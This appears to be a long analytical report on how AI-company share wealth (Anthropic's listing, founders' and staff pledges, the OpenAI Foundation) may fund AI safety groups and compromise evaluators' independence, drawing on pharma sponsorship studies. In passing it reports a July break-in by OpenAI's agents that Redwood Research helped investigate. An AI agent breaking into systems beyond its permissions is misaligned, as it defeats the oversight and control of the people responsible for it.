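Musk, Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried had all made money elsewhere before they put any into AI companies. The next large safety donors will probably be people who got rich by working at an AI company. Anthropic's founders and employees have pledged shares worth roughly $200 billion at the listing price, including the company's matching gifts. OpenAI's nonprofit parent had about $130 billion in assets at the start of 2026. By comparison, Coefficient Giving expects to give away about $2 billion this year across all its causes. Hardly any of the new money has reached a charity yet.

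### The listing

Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, which have gained value very quickly. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $965 billion in May 2026. When it listed on 19 November, the offer price of $83 a share implied a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The price fell as low as $73.85 the following week, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). On 3 December it reached about $122, a valuation of nearly $2.2 trillion according to ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026).

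Almost none of the money from the listing went to the people who have pledged to give. The public sale came to $93.5 billion after the banks used their option to buy extra shares, and seven business partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares. Existing shareholders sold fewer than 24 million shares for about $2 billion, according to Anthropic, and the company received the rest of the money.

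Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Such lock-ups are common because a rush of insider sales would push the share price down. The delay means nobody knows how much the first large gifts will be worth.

### The founders' pledge

When they started the company, the seven founders promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares. Daniela Amodei described the pledge to Fortune (2026) as part of how they think the company should be run. The pledged shares were worth $112 billion at the offer price. They would have been worth about $100 billion at the late-November low and $165 billion on 3 December.

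The pledge is not legally binding. American courts rarely enforce a general promise to give to charity one day, because no particular charity can claim the money. The pledge has no published deadline. The founders made it when their shares were worth little, and keeping it now would cost each of them about $16 billion at the offer price. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

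The founders would damage their reputations if they broke a promise they have repeated so publicly, and they would still have about $4 billion each if they kept it. However, a founder could spread the giving over 40 years without breaking the promise, which would do little to help safety groups that hired people in 2027.

### How the company matches employees' gifts

Early employees could pledge up to half of their shares and have Anthropic add three shares for each one they gave. Later hires get less generous terms. If an early employee with 100,000 shares pledges 50,000, the company adds 150,000, and charities eventually receive 200,000. At $83 a share, the gift is worth $16.6 million, of which $4.15 million comes from the employee.

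Other shareholders pay for the remaining three-quarters, because Anthropic issues new shares for the match, which dilutes their holdings. The company records the match as an expense but spends no cash on it, as Weinberg points out in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*. The match cost $541 million in 2025, about 4 per cent of operating expenses, according to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), a close reading of the prospectus on a website that discloses it is built with Claude. About half of the staff take part.

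The matching shares are Class N stock. This stock generally carries no vote, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a preliminary prospectus filed two days before the listing. A charity that keeps the shares has a financial stake in how well Anthropic does but no say in how the company behaves.

Employees often give through donor-advised funds. Donors get their tax deduction when they put the shares into the account, and US law sets no deadline for the money to reach a working charity. Adam Nash runs Daffy, one of the companies that offer these accounts to Anthropic's staff. He has an interest in predicting that young AI workers will give faster than earlier generations did, but he may be right.

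### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced the company's own fund. Anthropic then put 846,840,960 shares into the fund, or 5 per cent of the company counting all the shares that staff might receive later. The announcement made the contribution subject to shareholders' approval, but eight days later the prospectus described it as done and did not mention a vote, as Token Runner noticed.

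The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so it is not legally a charity and has no minimum payout. Until Anthropic's directors approve a separate governance structure, they decide who gets the money, and they can sell or transfer the shares. Anthropic has made a public commitment about its fund, but unlike an employee who gives to a donor-advised fund, it still controls the shares.

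Anthropic's unusual board makes this arrangement less worrying. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the directors. If it does, most of the people who decide on the fund's gifts will have been chosen by trustees who gain nothing from a higher share price. As directors of Anthropic, though, they will still have a duty to consider its shareholders.

The board may also add up to another 2 per cent of the company to the fund each time the share price rises 50 per cent above the previous milestone. The first milestone is $124.50, which is 50 per cent above the offer price but only slightly above the price on 3 December. The shares must have closed above it on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, so the board can't add any before spring 2027. If the price reached $124.50 and the board added the full 2 per cent, the fund would grow from about $70 billion at the offer price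 to about $150 billion.

Anthropic says the fund's shares will not pay for lobbying or political giving. This removes an obvious way for the company to buy influence over its own regulation. It also means that groups can't get money from the fund to lobby for AI laws, including laws Anthropic dislikes.

Anthropic says that the founders' pledges, the staff scheme and the new fund together come to roughly 20 per cent of its shares. It has not published how much of this comes from staff, but subtracting the other two parts gives a rough figure:

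| Source of gifts | Shares | At the $83 offer price | At $122 on 3 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | 1.35bn | $112bn | $165bn |
| Staff pledges and company match | about 1.2bn | about $100bn | about $145bn |
| Public Benefit Fund | 0.85bn | $70bn | $103bn |

The middle row could easily be wrong by $14 billion or more, because "roughly 20 per cent" is a rounded figure and each percentage point is worth $14 billion at the offer price. Even so, the staff pledges and the match seem to be nearly as large as the founders' pledges, so much of the money could depend on the choices of a few thousand people, most of whom have never run a charity.

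### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's charitable money is in one institution, the OpenAI Foundation, which is the nonprofit that Musk and Open Philanthropy once funded. When OpenAI finished its restructuring in October 2025, the foundation got 26 per cent of the for-profit company and kept the power to appoint its directors. In January, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reported that the foundation had $130 billion in assets, most of which is that stake. OpenAI's latest target for a private valuation is $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). At that valuation, an undiluted 26 per cent would be worth $325 billion.

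The OpenAI Foundation has far more formal power over OpenAI than any safety donor has over Anthropic, but as of January, all but one of its directors also sat on the company's board. Orson Aguilar, a leader of Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations, asked whether the foundation was a true one or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

The foundation's directors face a direct conflict between its wealth and its supervisory role. If they delayed a model for more safety tests, and the delay cut 2 per cent from the value of a company worth $500 billion, the foundation's stake would fall by $2.6 billion. That is more than twice the $1 billion it has set as its minimum spending for 2026. The foundation will have more to give if OpenAI succeeds, which Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, has presented as an advantage, but the same link might make the directors hesitate to order a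 delay. The attorneys general of California and Delaware acknowledged concerns about conflicts of interest and attached oversight conditions when they approved the restructuring.

Despite its name, the foundation is legally a public charity, so it doesn't have to pay out 5 per cent of its assets each year as a private foundation does. It has promised $25 billion for two areas, curing diseases and "technical solutions to AI resilience". In January OpenAI would not give a timetable for spending it. AI resilience could include research on whether OpenAI's models are dangerous, but it could also mean protecting hospitals and power grids from attackers who use AI, which involves no scrutiny of OpenAI.

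The OpenAI Foundation's early grants were small and mostly had little to do with safety. In December 2025 it gave $40.5 million to more than 200 nonprofits for work such as civic engagement and job training. OpenAI also started a $2 million programme of research on AI harms, which some critics called "grantwashing" because they thought it could draw researchers into conflicts of interest for very little money.

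One of the December grants suggests that the OpenAI Foundation doesn't automatically exclude its critics. It gave $450,000 to PICO California, a network of community groups that belongs to the Eyes on OpenAI coalition. PICO's director told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the grant had no restrictions on advocacy beyond the standard legal ones and that PICO would stay active in the coalition. Meanwhile, OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed other members, including the San Francisco Foundation. The PICO grant is only one case, and the sum is tiny for a donor of this size.

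### Ransohoff's estimate

In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, published the best-known estimate of how much AI wealth could go to charity. She put the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees at about $370 billion. Giving away 10 per cent of that each year would add roughly $37 billion to annual giving, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, has used a figure of $40 billion, which appears to restate hers.

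The estimate assumes that people keep their pledges and that the shares hold their value. Anthropic's valuation has more than doubled since May, so the pool is probably much larger now. Ransohoff thought that annual giving could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors paid out faster. To reach $100 billion, donors would have to give away about 13.5 per cent of a doubled pool of $740 billion each year.

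The 10 per cent payout rate is the weakest assumption. It is twice the legal minimum for private foundations, and neither donor-advised funds nor the OpenAI Foundation has a minimum. The foundation plans to give $1 billion in 2026, less than 1 per cent of its January assets. If everybody gave at that rate, $370 billion would produce under $3 billion a year. The actual rate is more likely to fall between the two, since some employees have been planning their giving for years.

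Spending so much money well is also difficult. Kumar Garg, president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that it is "not an automatic step". AI safety has a severe shortage of grantmakers. Julian Hazell, who works at Coefficient Giving, has estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world do serious work on choosing AI safety grants.

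### How much of it is for AI safety

Much of the $37 billion a year reported in headlines will go to causes other than AI safety, so safety groups could easily overestimate how much they will receive. The OpenAI Foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving to lead its work on disease. Coefficient Giving itself is spending about half of its 2026 budget on global health charities recommended by GiveWell. People in effective altruism have long supported work on extreme poverty and farm animals, and Anthropic's employees may well do the same. The Treasury secretary has said that at least one Anthropic founder plans to give to Trump Accounts, a US government savings programme for children.

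Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund may contribute little to outside safety work. The company says it does its AI safety and interpretability research in-house because that work has commercial value as well as public benefit. It suggests using the fund for large donations to established nonprofits, payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. The fund could still support safety groups, but Anthropic has not said it will.

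Even a small fraction of the total would greatly increase funding for AI safety. One-tenth of Ransohoff's figure of $37 billion is $3.7 billion a year, about 26 times what Coefficient Giving's technical safety team gave in 2025. One-tenth is only an illustration, because nobody has published a reliable breakdown of what Anthropic's staff intend to support.

### If the shares halve

An imaginary safety group spends $10 million a year. A foundation with 80 per cent of its assets in Anthropic provides $6 million. Anthropic employees provide $3 million through donor-advised funds that still hold only Anthropic shares. A donor with no AI investments provides the last $1 million. Then Anthropic's share price halves, and each funder cuts all its grants in proportion to the fall in its assets.

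| Funder | Grant before | Part of assets in Anthropic | Grant after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | $6.0m | 80% | $3.6m |
| Employees' donor-advised funds | $3.0m | 100% | $1.5m |
| Donor without AI shares | $1.0m | 0% | $1.0m |
| Total | $10.0m | | $6.1m |

The group loses 39 per cent of its income. Its exposure to any change in the share price is each funder's fraction of the budget multiplied by the fraction of that funder's assets in Anthropic, added up across all funders: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.78. Each 1 per cent fall in the share price therefore costs the group 0.78 per cent of its budget, or $78,000.

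The effect on staff would be worse. If the group had already committed $2 million to rent and computing, the money for salaries would fall from $8 million to $4.1 million. At $250,000 a person, it could pay 16 people instead of 32.

Funders can limit how much a fall in their assets reduces their grants. A foundation that bases its grants on its average assets over three years would cut them by only about 13 per cent in the first year, and any funder can spend a larger share of its remaining assets. But funders also have commitments they can't easily reduce. If the foundation had promised fixed sums to hospitals, it might have to cut its safety grants by more than 40 per cent.

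The group's exposure in this example comes from its donors' Anthropic shares. If the shares lose value, the donors have less money to give. No donor has asked the group for anything, and the donors could be hands-off and even want to hear bad news about Anthropic. The exposure would still remain if every grant agreement guaranteed complete editorial freedom.

A serious accident with an AI model could also cause the shares to fall, and the group would then have to dismiss researchers just when the public most needed them to investigate. TNW argues that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that its budget depends on what the AI companies are worth. The article's example supports this only weakly. Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit that helped to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July, has a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient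 Giving. Coefficient's money has come overwhelmingly from Facebook shares, although Moskovitz and Tuna have also moved Anthropic stock into a nonprofit. TNW's description would fit much better if employees' gifts became the field's main source of income.

A group in this position would have very little financial reason to suppress an ordinary critical report. One harsh evaluation of Claude is unlikely to move the share price by even 1 per cent, and a fall of that size would cost the group $78,000, less than half of one salary. But a successful campaign for a long halt to AI training could plausibly halve the share price and cut the group's budget by more than a third. People who believe that AI may kill everyone would presumably accept that loss, but they would have to plan for it.

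## Arguments about how a donor's shares could change what grantees say

A donor's shares in Anthropic can affect what a safety group writes about Claude only if the donor, a grants officer or the researcher behaves differently because of them. A fall in the share price may cut the group's budget, but that alone does not change what it writes. Critics have suggested several ways the shares could change someone's behavior, and each would leave different evidence.

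### From pressure to shared beliefs

A donor could tell a grantee to soften, delay or drop a report. Emails, earlier drafts or former employees could reveal the request. That would embarrass the donor, the grantee and the company, so direct pressure is probably rare.

A donor can change which findings get published by choosing whom to fund, which is much safer for the donor than pressing grantees to change what they say. Suppose ten honest groups study AI companies. Five use methods that tend to find serious faults at Anthropic, and five use methods that tend to find small ones. A donor funds four of the milder groups and one of the harsher ones, and the other five close. Four-fifths of the surviving groups now publish mild reports, although no group has changed its findings. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) describes this effect in social media research,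 where companies can bias the scientific record without fraud by supporting scientists whose topics and methods tend to suit them. Readers can't detect the selection from published reports, because the unfunded groups never produced theirs. An investigator would need the rejected applications to check whether critics of Anthropic did worse than equally competent applicants.

Researchers who hope for another grant can censor themselves without any pressure from the donor, by leaving out whatever they guess the donor would dislike. They may guess wrong. Moskovitz has publicly asked Anthropic and its rivals to slow down, but a cautious grantee could have spent the previous years avoiding that subject for fear of displeasing him. If self-censorship is common, researchers' criticism of AI companies should be harsher in anonymous surveys than in signed reports, and harsher at the start of a five-year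 grant than in the months before a renewal.

An evaluator's fear of losing access to a company has little to do with its donors. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that technology companies control the data outsiders need to study their products. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence METR found most informative because Anthropic removed it, although METR was free to disclose the removal. An evaluator that depends on such access has a reason to stay on good terms with the company even if none of its donors own AI shares. One could look for this effect by comparing evaluators that work inside companies with groups that test only products anyone can buy.

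Friendships could influence what grantees say in much the same way. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that METR would probably have to stand aside under the rules for financial auditors, since an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under review would generally have a conflict of interest. If friendships with particular people shape criticism, groups close to the Amodeis should have become harsher towards OpenAI after the siblings left it at the end of 2020, though OpenAI may also have deserved more criticism by then.

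Researchers may also hope for a job at the company. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a revolving door between AI companies, effective altruist charities and evaluators. One example is Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, worked at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy and now runs Guidelight, an evaluation group. A career like this shows knowledge of the field, and people who have worked at a company can become its critics as well as its friends. It would be stronger evidence that job prospects affect what researchers say if those who later joined Anthropic had written about it less critically beforehand than colleagues who stayed where they were.

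Prior agreement between donor and grantee is the explanation hardest to separate from the influence of money. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, cites a New York Times investigation that traced Dario Amodei's ties to effective altruism to 2008, when he got involved with GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded. In 2010, eleven years before Anthropic existed, Amodei wrote a post for GiveWell's blog about whether to give $10,000 to a group that fought tuberculosis in adults or to one that vaccinated African children.

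A donor who believed in 2021 that powerful AI was coming anyway and that careful people should build it first would have been unusually likely to buy Anthropic shares and to fund researchers who agreed. Those researchers would probably have rated Anthropic above its rivals, and they would have written the same reports if the donor had never bought shares. To an outsider, though, the donor would appear to be paying for praise of his own company.

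People can also put their beliefs ahead of the value of their shares. Pho and Waldron (2026) report in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that OpenAI's employees sided with Anthropic, a direct competitor, in their political donations, although their pay presumably depends on OpenAI's success.

The best way to tell whether a donor's shares shaped a grantee's view is to check when the grantee first held it. If a group held its view of Anthropic before its first grant, and similar groups without Anthropic-linked donors hold it too, the shares probably did not cause it. Grants can still make the view more influential, because the groups that hold it can afford to hire staff.

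### The Moloch essay

The essay about Moloch posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2026 combines an argument about how grantees are chosen with one about shared beliefs. In an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, Moloch stands for traps in which each person acts sensibly but the result is one nobody wanted.

The chain began when effective altruists decided that AI safety was a top cause. People who agreed took jobs at AI companies, and some of those companies became so valuable that their staff became rich. These employees now give through the advisers and funds that effective altruists built, and some of their money reaches the groups that evaluate their employers. A commenter added that the selection starts even earlier, with the kind of person who goes to work at Anthropic.

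The author thinks the argument is weakest where it moves from many similar donations to "capture", since a community may just be funding what it believes in. The author responds by defining a group as captured once its funding has weakened its ability to publish findings that threaten the funder's interests, even if it has never needed to use that ability. By this definition, an institute that lives on a drug company's money has this problem even if the drug works and the researchers are honest, because honest researchers can be just as dependent on the money as dishonest ones.

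The definition makes capture very hard to observe, since nobody can measure a capacity that a group has had no occasion to use. The essay also argues that a captured community would excuse itself by saying its powerful members mean well. A healthy community might say that too, so the answer settles nothing. But the essay also makes predictions, which is more than most critics of these ties have done. If the author is right, then by March 2031:

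- money from Anthropic shares should supply a dominant part of funding for AI safety nonprofits, which the author puts at more than 40 per cent;
- groups that have recommended binding limits on frontier AI should have grown more slowly than the field's total funding;
- METR's budget should have grown more slowly than those of evaluators aligned with Anthropic, unless METR finds substantial government or other non-industry money.

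The author would accept being wrong if more than half of the funding came from outside the industry and the groups' findings had led to binding constraints on Anthropic.

These thresholds overlap. If Anthropic money made up 45 per cent of the total and non-industry money 55 per cent, the first prediction would come true, but half of the condition for being wrong would also be met. It is also unclear how to classify a grant from a foundation that owns both Facebook and Anthropic shares. The 40 per cent figure measures only dependence, which could be high without affecting what groups publish.

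Slow growth among groups that want binding limits would be better evidence, though it could have innocent causes, such as the refusal of Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund to pay for any lobbying. The prediction about METR is the oddest of the three because it treats METR as an independent evaluator that donors may deprive of funding, while Gyges regards METR as already too close to Anthropic.

### Donors who give everything away

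A donor who has promised every share to charity still has an interest in the share price, because a higher price gives them more to donate. In one respect this interest is stronger than a desire for personal wealth, because a donor with $5 billion has little left to buy for themselves with another billion but can always use it to try to prevent human extinction.

The same donor also wants to prevent AI from killing people, so he would have no sensible reason to hide a catastrophic flaw for the sake of a bigger grant budget. He would be more tempted to hide less serious findings. If he holds $10 billion of shares and a report cuts their price by 1 per cent, his future grantees lose $100 million. Even without being selfish, he could persuade himself that $100 million of safety research is worth more than one embarrassing chapter about Claude's safeguards. Few reports would move the price that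 much.

Putting the shares into a foundation or donor-advised fund leaves this interest in place until the fund sells them. Bak-Coleman goes further and argues that independence depends on how a reasonable outsider would see the whole structure, not on individual transfers or good intentions. He takes this test from METR's own policy, under which the question is whether full disclosure of a conflict would leave an unaffiliated person with materially less trust in an assessment. He asks readers to imagine a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paying evaluators of BP and Shell.

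Most people would distrust those evaluators, and METR has little basis for objecting to the test because it wrote the test itself. But distrust doesn't show that a report is wrong, and the comparison omits that Tallinn funds MIRI, which wants to stop the work that makes his shares valuable. People would be more puzzled than alarmed by an oil investor who funded a campaign to end drilling.

### The case for owning the shares

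In an online discussion, Tallinn described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argued that prominent founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have raised as much without him, perhaps at a better valuation. Worried investors can also press a company from inside to be careful and try to get people who share their concerns onto its board.

Those two arguments conflict, because an investor who is easy to replace can't put pressure on a company by threatening to withhold money. If founders listen to an investor because they share his fears, they might have listened to him without the investment. At DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, the directors whom safety donors supplied or supported were gone within about four years, which suggests this kind of influence is hard to keep.

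Investing also makes a donor somewhat less independent. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, partly because he did not want to signal approval of its plans and partly because he feared becoming biased in its favour. Tallinn said that he too had hesitated over signalling approval.

Another argument for owning the shares is mission hedging, which means investing to have the most money when one's cause needs it most. For example, a foundation that fights climate change might buy oil shares, because they would rise if the world burned more oil.

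Suppose a donor with $100 million to invest thinks AI is equally likely to advance fast or slowly. An index fund, which owns a little of every large company, will grow to $150 million either way. AI shares will be worth $250 million if AI advances fast and $50 million if it advances slowly, which also averages $150 million. A grant dollar does one unit of good if AI advances slowly and three if it advances fast, because fast progress is more dangerous and leaves less time. The index fund produces 0.5 × 150 × 3 + 0.5 × 150 × 1 = 300 million units on average. The AI shares produce 0.5 × 250 × 3 + 0.5 × 50 × 1 = 400 million, a third more.

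*Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?*, a question posted online, raises the obvious objection. Donations are probably most needed if advanced AI goes badly, and AI shares would probably crash in that case. The example can accommodate this by splitting the fast outcome in two, while keeping the same averages for the share price and for the value of a dollar:

| Outcome | Chance | Good per dollar | Index fund | AI shares |
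|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress that goes well | 25% | 1 | $150m | $450m |
| Fast progress that goes badly | 25% | 5 | $150m | $50m |
| Slow progress | 50% | 1 | $150m | $50m |
| Average good, in units | | | 300m | 200m |

The AI shares now do a third less good than the index fund, so whether they work as a hedge depends on why they might fall. If they fall because AI turns out to be less powerful than investors hoped, the donor loses money when it matters least, and the first calculation is closer to the truth. If they fall after a disaster, the donor has less money when it matters most, though by then it may be too late for grants to help much.

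Evidence that AI shares track AI progress was also weak in a detailed 2022 analysis, which put the correlation at 0.3 at best (1 would be a perfect match). It found that hedging usually did worse than a diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money. Anthropic is a much more direct bet on AI than any stock publicly traded then. But Tallinn has acknowledged that his policy does not work well if powerful AI arrives very soon, because shares in private companies are hard to sell in time. Anthropic's listing should ease that problem.

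Even if hedging works, it is a poor reason to own Anthropic shares in particular. Donors who think Anthropic is the most careful company should expect outside safety grants to matter least if it wins, so by their own logic they should hedge with shares in its most reckless competitor. Any such hedge also deliberately creates a conflict of interest, because the donor gets richer as the danger grows. The extra grants would have to do enough good to outweigh the loss of trust.

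### Too soft or too loud

Gyges and Bak-Coleman worry that people with these ties can't hold Anthropic to account. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, thinks that alarm about AI serves the company. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He meant that Anthropic uses fear to obtain strict rules that only it can easily follow, according to Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* Regulatory capture usually means that an industry gains control of its own regulator. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

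Sacks soon extended the charge to donors. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' distrust of AI. Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traces more than $1 billion of spending on AI's existential risks to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried. As proof of the money's effect, he cited a poll in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents but only 39 per cent of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The poll can't show that the spending caused this gap, because the two countries differ in many other ways. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not what these donors talk about.

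In September 2026 Kevin Bass, who posts on X as kevinnbass, described a loop in which Anthropic's rising shares pay for both METR and groups that spread alarm. The alarm, he said, creates demand for regulation, METR is ready to supply it, and Anthropic becomes even more valuable. Three days later Crozier (2026) made a similar charge in the press, in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. A report by the Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group, *The $43 Billion Machine*, calls such grantees "front groups".

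Bass's main example of a group that spreads alarm is the Tarbell Center, which pays the salaries of journalists at other news organisations. Its director, Cillian Crosson, said that the journalists and their newsrooms have complete autonomy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. If so, donors can't change an article. They could still affect coverage by influencing which journalists the centre chooses, although the centre says it ignores applicants' ideology.

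Alarm about AI also predates donors' shares in Anthropic. By 2011 Tallinn already feared human extinction from AI, and Open Philanthropy was funding safety work before Anthropic existed. Anthropic's success can't have started the alarm, though it may increase it in future.

Whether regulation would help Anthropic is less clear. In August, after the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosted, Amodei wrote that the company tries to propose rules that slow the leading developers and spare smaller ones, often by exempting companies below a certain revenue, Kahn reported. Such an exemption protects startups but may not protect a mid-sized competitor. Compliance that cost $20 million a year would take 4 per cent of the revenue of a company that earned $500 million, but 0.03 per cent of Anthropic's at the $65 billion annual rate reported that month. A rule could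 therefore burden Anthropic and still help it against some rivals.

People who favour strong rules for big companies are suspicious too. Anthropic and OpenAI want permission under competition law to slow down together. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks told them to stop asking for it "so you can form a cartel" and also questioned METR's independence. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) also describes the request as a ruse, but calls for public rules for talks about slowing down. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that Amodei gave the money to a political group that supports AI regulation. The gift shows that he wants regulation, as he says openly, but not whether he wants it for profit.

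The two charges can both be true. A group that frightened people about AI in general and went easy on Anthropic would suit a shareholder very well. But the charges predict different things, and shared belief predicts something else again:

| Observation | Ties make groups soft | Ties fund useful alarm | Shared beliefs explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings about Claude | Milder than for similar faults in rivals' models | As frightening as findings about rivals | Follow the same criteria before and after a grant |
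| Laws Anthropic opposes | Groups stay quiet | Groups prefer laws that burden rivals more | Groups back laws that fit their earlier views |
| Budgets of groups that want binding limits | Grow more slowly than the field | Grow faster than the field | Depend on how many donors agree |
| After a donor sells the shares | More criticism of Anthropic | Less campaigning for regulation | Little change |

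The arguments disagree most clearly about budgets. The Moloch essay predicts that donors will neglect groups that want binding limits, whereas Bass's loop implies that campaigners for regulation should receive more funding as Anthropic grows. Grant records could show which is happening, if researchers distinguish limits that would hurt Anthropic from rules it supports.

California's AI bills offer a small test of whether a donor's shares determine what grantees say. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) notes that Anthropic opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and endorsed the far weaker SB 53 a year later. After lawmakers amended SB 1047, Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047 from the start, although Open Philanthropy had funded the centre and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. If the group had based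 its position on a donor's shares, it would have waited for Anthropic's view before backing the bill.

Harsh reports about Claude would be evidence against the charge that grantees are soft on Anthropic, but Bass could dismiss them, since he says frightening findings create hype for Anthropic's models. If he counts both praise and criticism of Claude as support for his theory, reports about Claude can't test it. The laws that funded groups support are a better test, especially any that would cost Anthropic more than its competitors.

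## What studies of sponsorship in other fields found

Drug trials are the best place to measure how funding affects research because there are thousands of them, many address nearly the same question, and most reports name the sponsor. Researchers have published hundreds of comparisons of industry-funded trials with other trials since the mid-1990s, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

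### Drug and device trials

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues, is the standard summary. Cochrane is an international network that pools medical evidence. The review covers 75 papers that sorted drug or device studies by who paid for them and compared the outcomes. Together, these papers compared more than 8,000 trials.

The review gives its results as risk ratios. A risk ratio is the rate at which something happens in one group divided by the rate in another, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. For results on whether a product works, Lundh and his colleagues found a ratio of 1.27, which means that company-funded trials were 27 per cent more likely than independently funded ones to favour the product. If 60 of 100 independently funded trials favoured a drug, for example, about 76 of 100 company-funded trials would.

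| Industry-sponsored studies compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results show that the product works | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |

The review grades the evidence as moderate for the first row, low for the second and very low for the third. The interval for harms is so wide that company funding could make favourable findings anywhere from much rarer to nearly three times as common. This uncertainty matters here because a report on the dangers of an AI model is more like a study of side effects than a test of whether a pill works.

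Ordinary measures of study quality did not explain the gap. Industry-sponsored studies were no worse at assigning patients at random, keeping track of them or reporting all the planned outcomes. They did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment.

A well-run trial can still favour its sponsor through the framing of the question, the design, the analysis, selective reporting or "spin" in the conclusions, according to the review, as reported by Medical Xpress (2017). A company might, for instance, run a trial flawlessly but compare its drug with too low a dose of a competitor's.

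Some of the favourable results could have an innocent explanation, since companies may pay mainly for trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work. That would not explain the last row of the table, because researchers have no reason to write conclusions that fit their own data less well just because a drug is promising.

More recent trials show the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found favourable results in 279 of 303 trials funded by industry alone (92 per cent) and in 85 of 106 with both industry and other funding (80 per cent), a risk ratio of 1.15. The ratio would probably be higher if the trials with mixed funding had taken no industry money.

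The study itself reports an odds ratio of 2.9 for the same trials. Odds are the number of favourable results divided by the number of unfavourable ones, so the calculation is (279 ÷ 24) ÷ (85 ÷ 21). When most trials are favourable, an odds ratio is much larger than a risk ratio, so readers who confuse the two will think the effect is far bigger than it is.

The evidence is weaker for clinical guidelines, in which panels of experts advise doctors on treatment. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a 2020 review that found favourable recommendations were 1.26 times as likely when there was a conflict of interest. The confidence interval for that ratio ran from 0.93 to 1.69, so there may be no effect.

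### Reviews of passive smoking

*Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 review articles published between 1980 and 1995. Two assessors judged the articles' quality without knowing who had written them or what the study was testing. Thirty-nine of the reviews concluded that passive smoking is harmless, and authors with ties to the tobacco industry had written 29 of those. The study counted authors as having ties if they were known to have taken the industry's money or joined in activities it sponsored.

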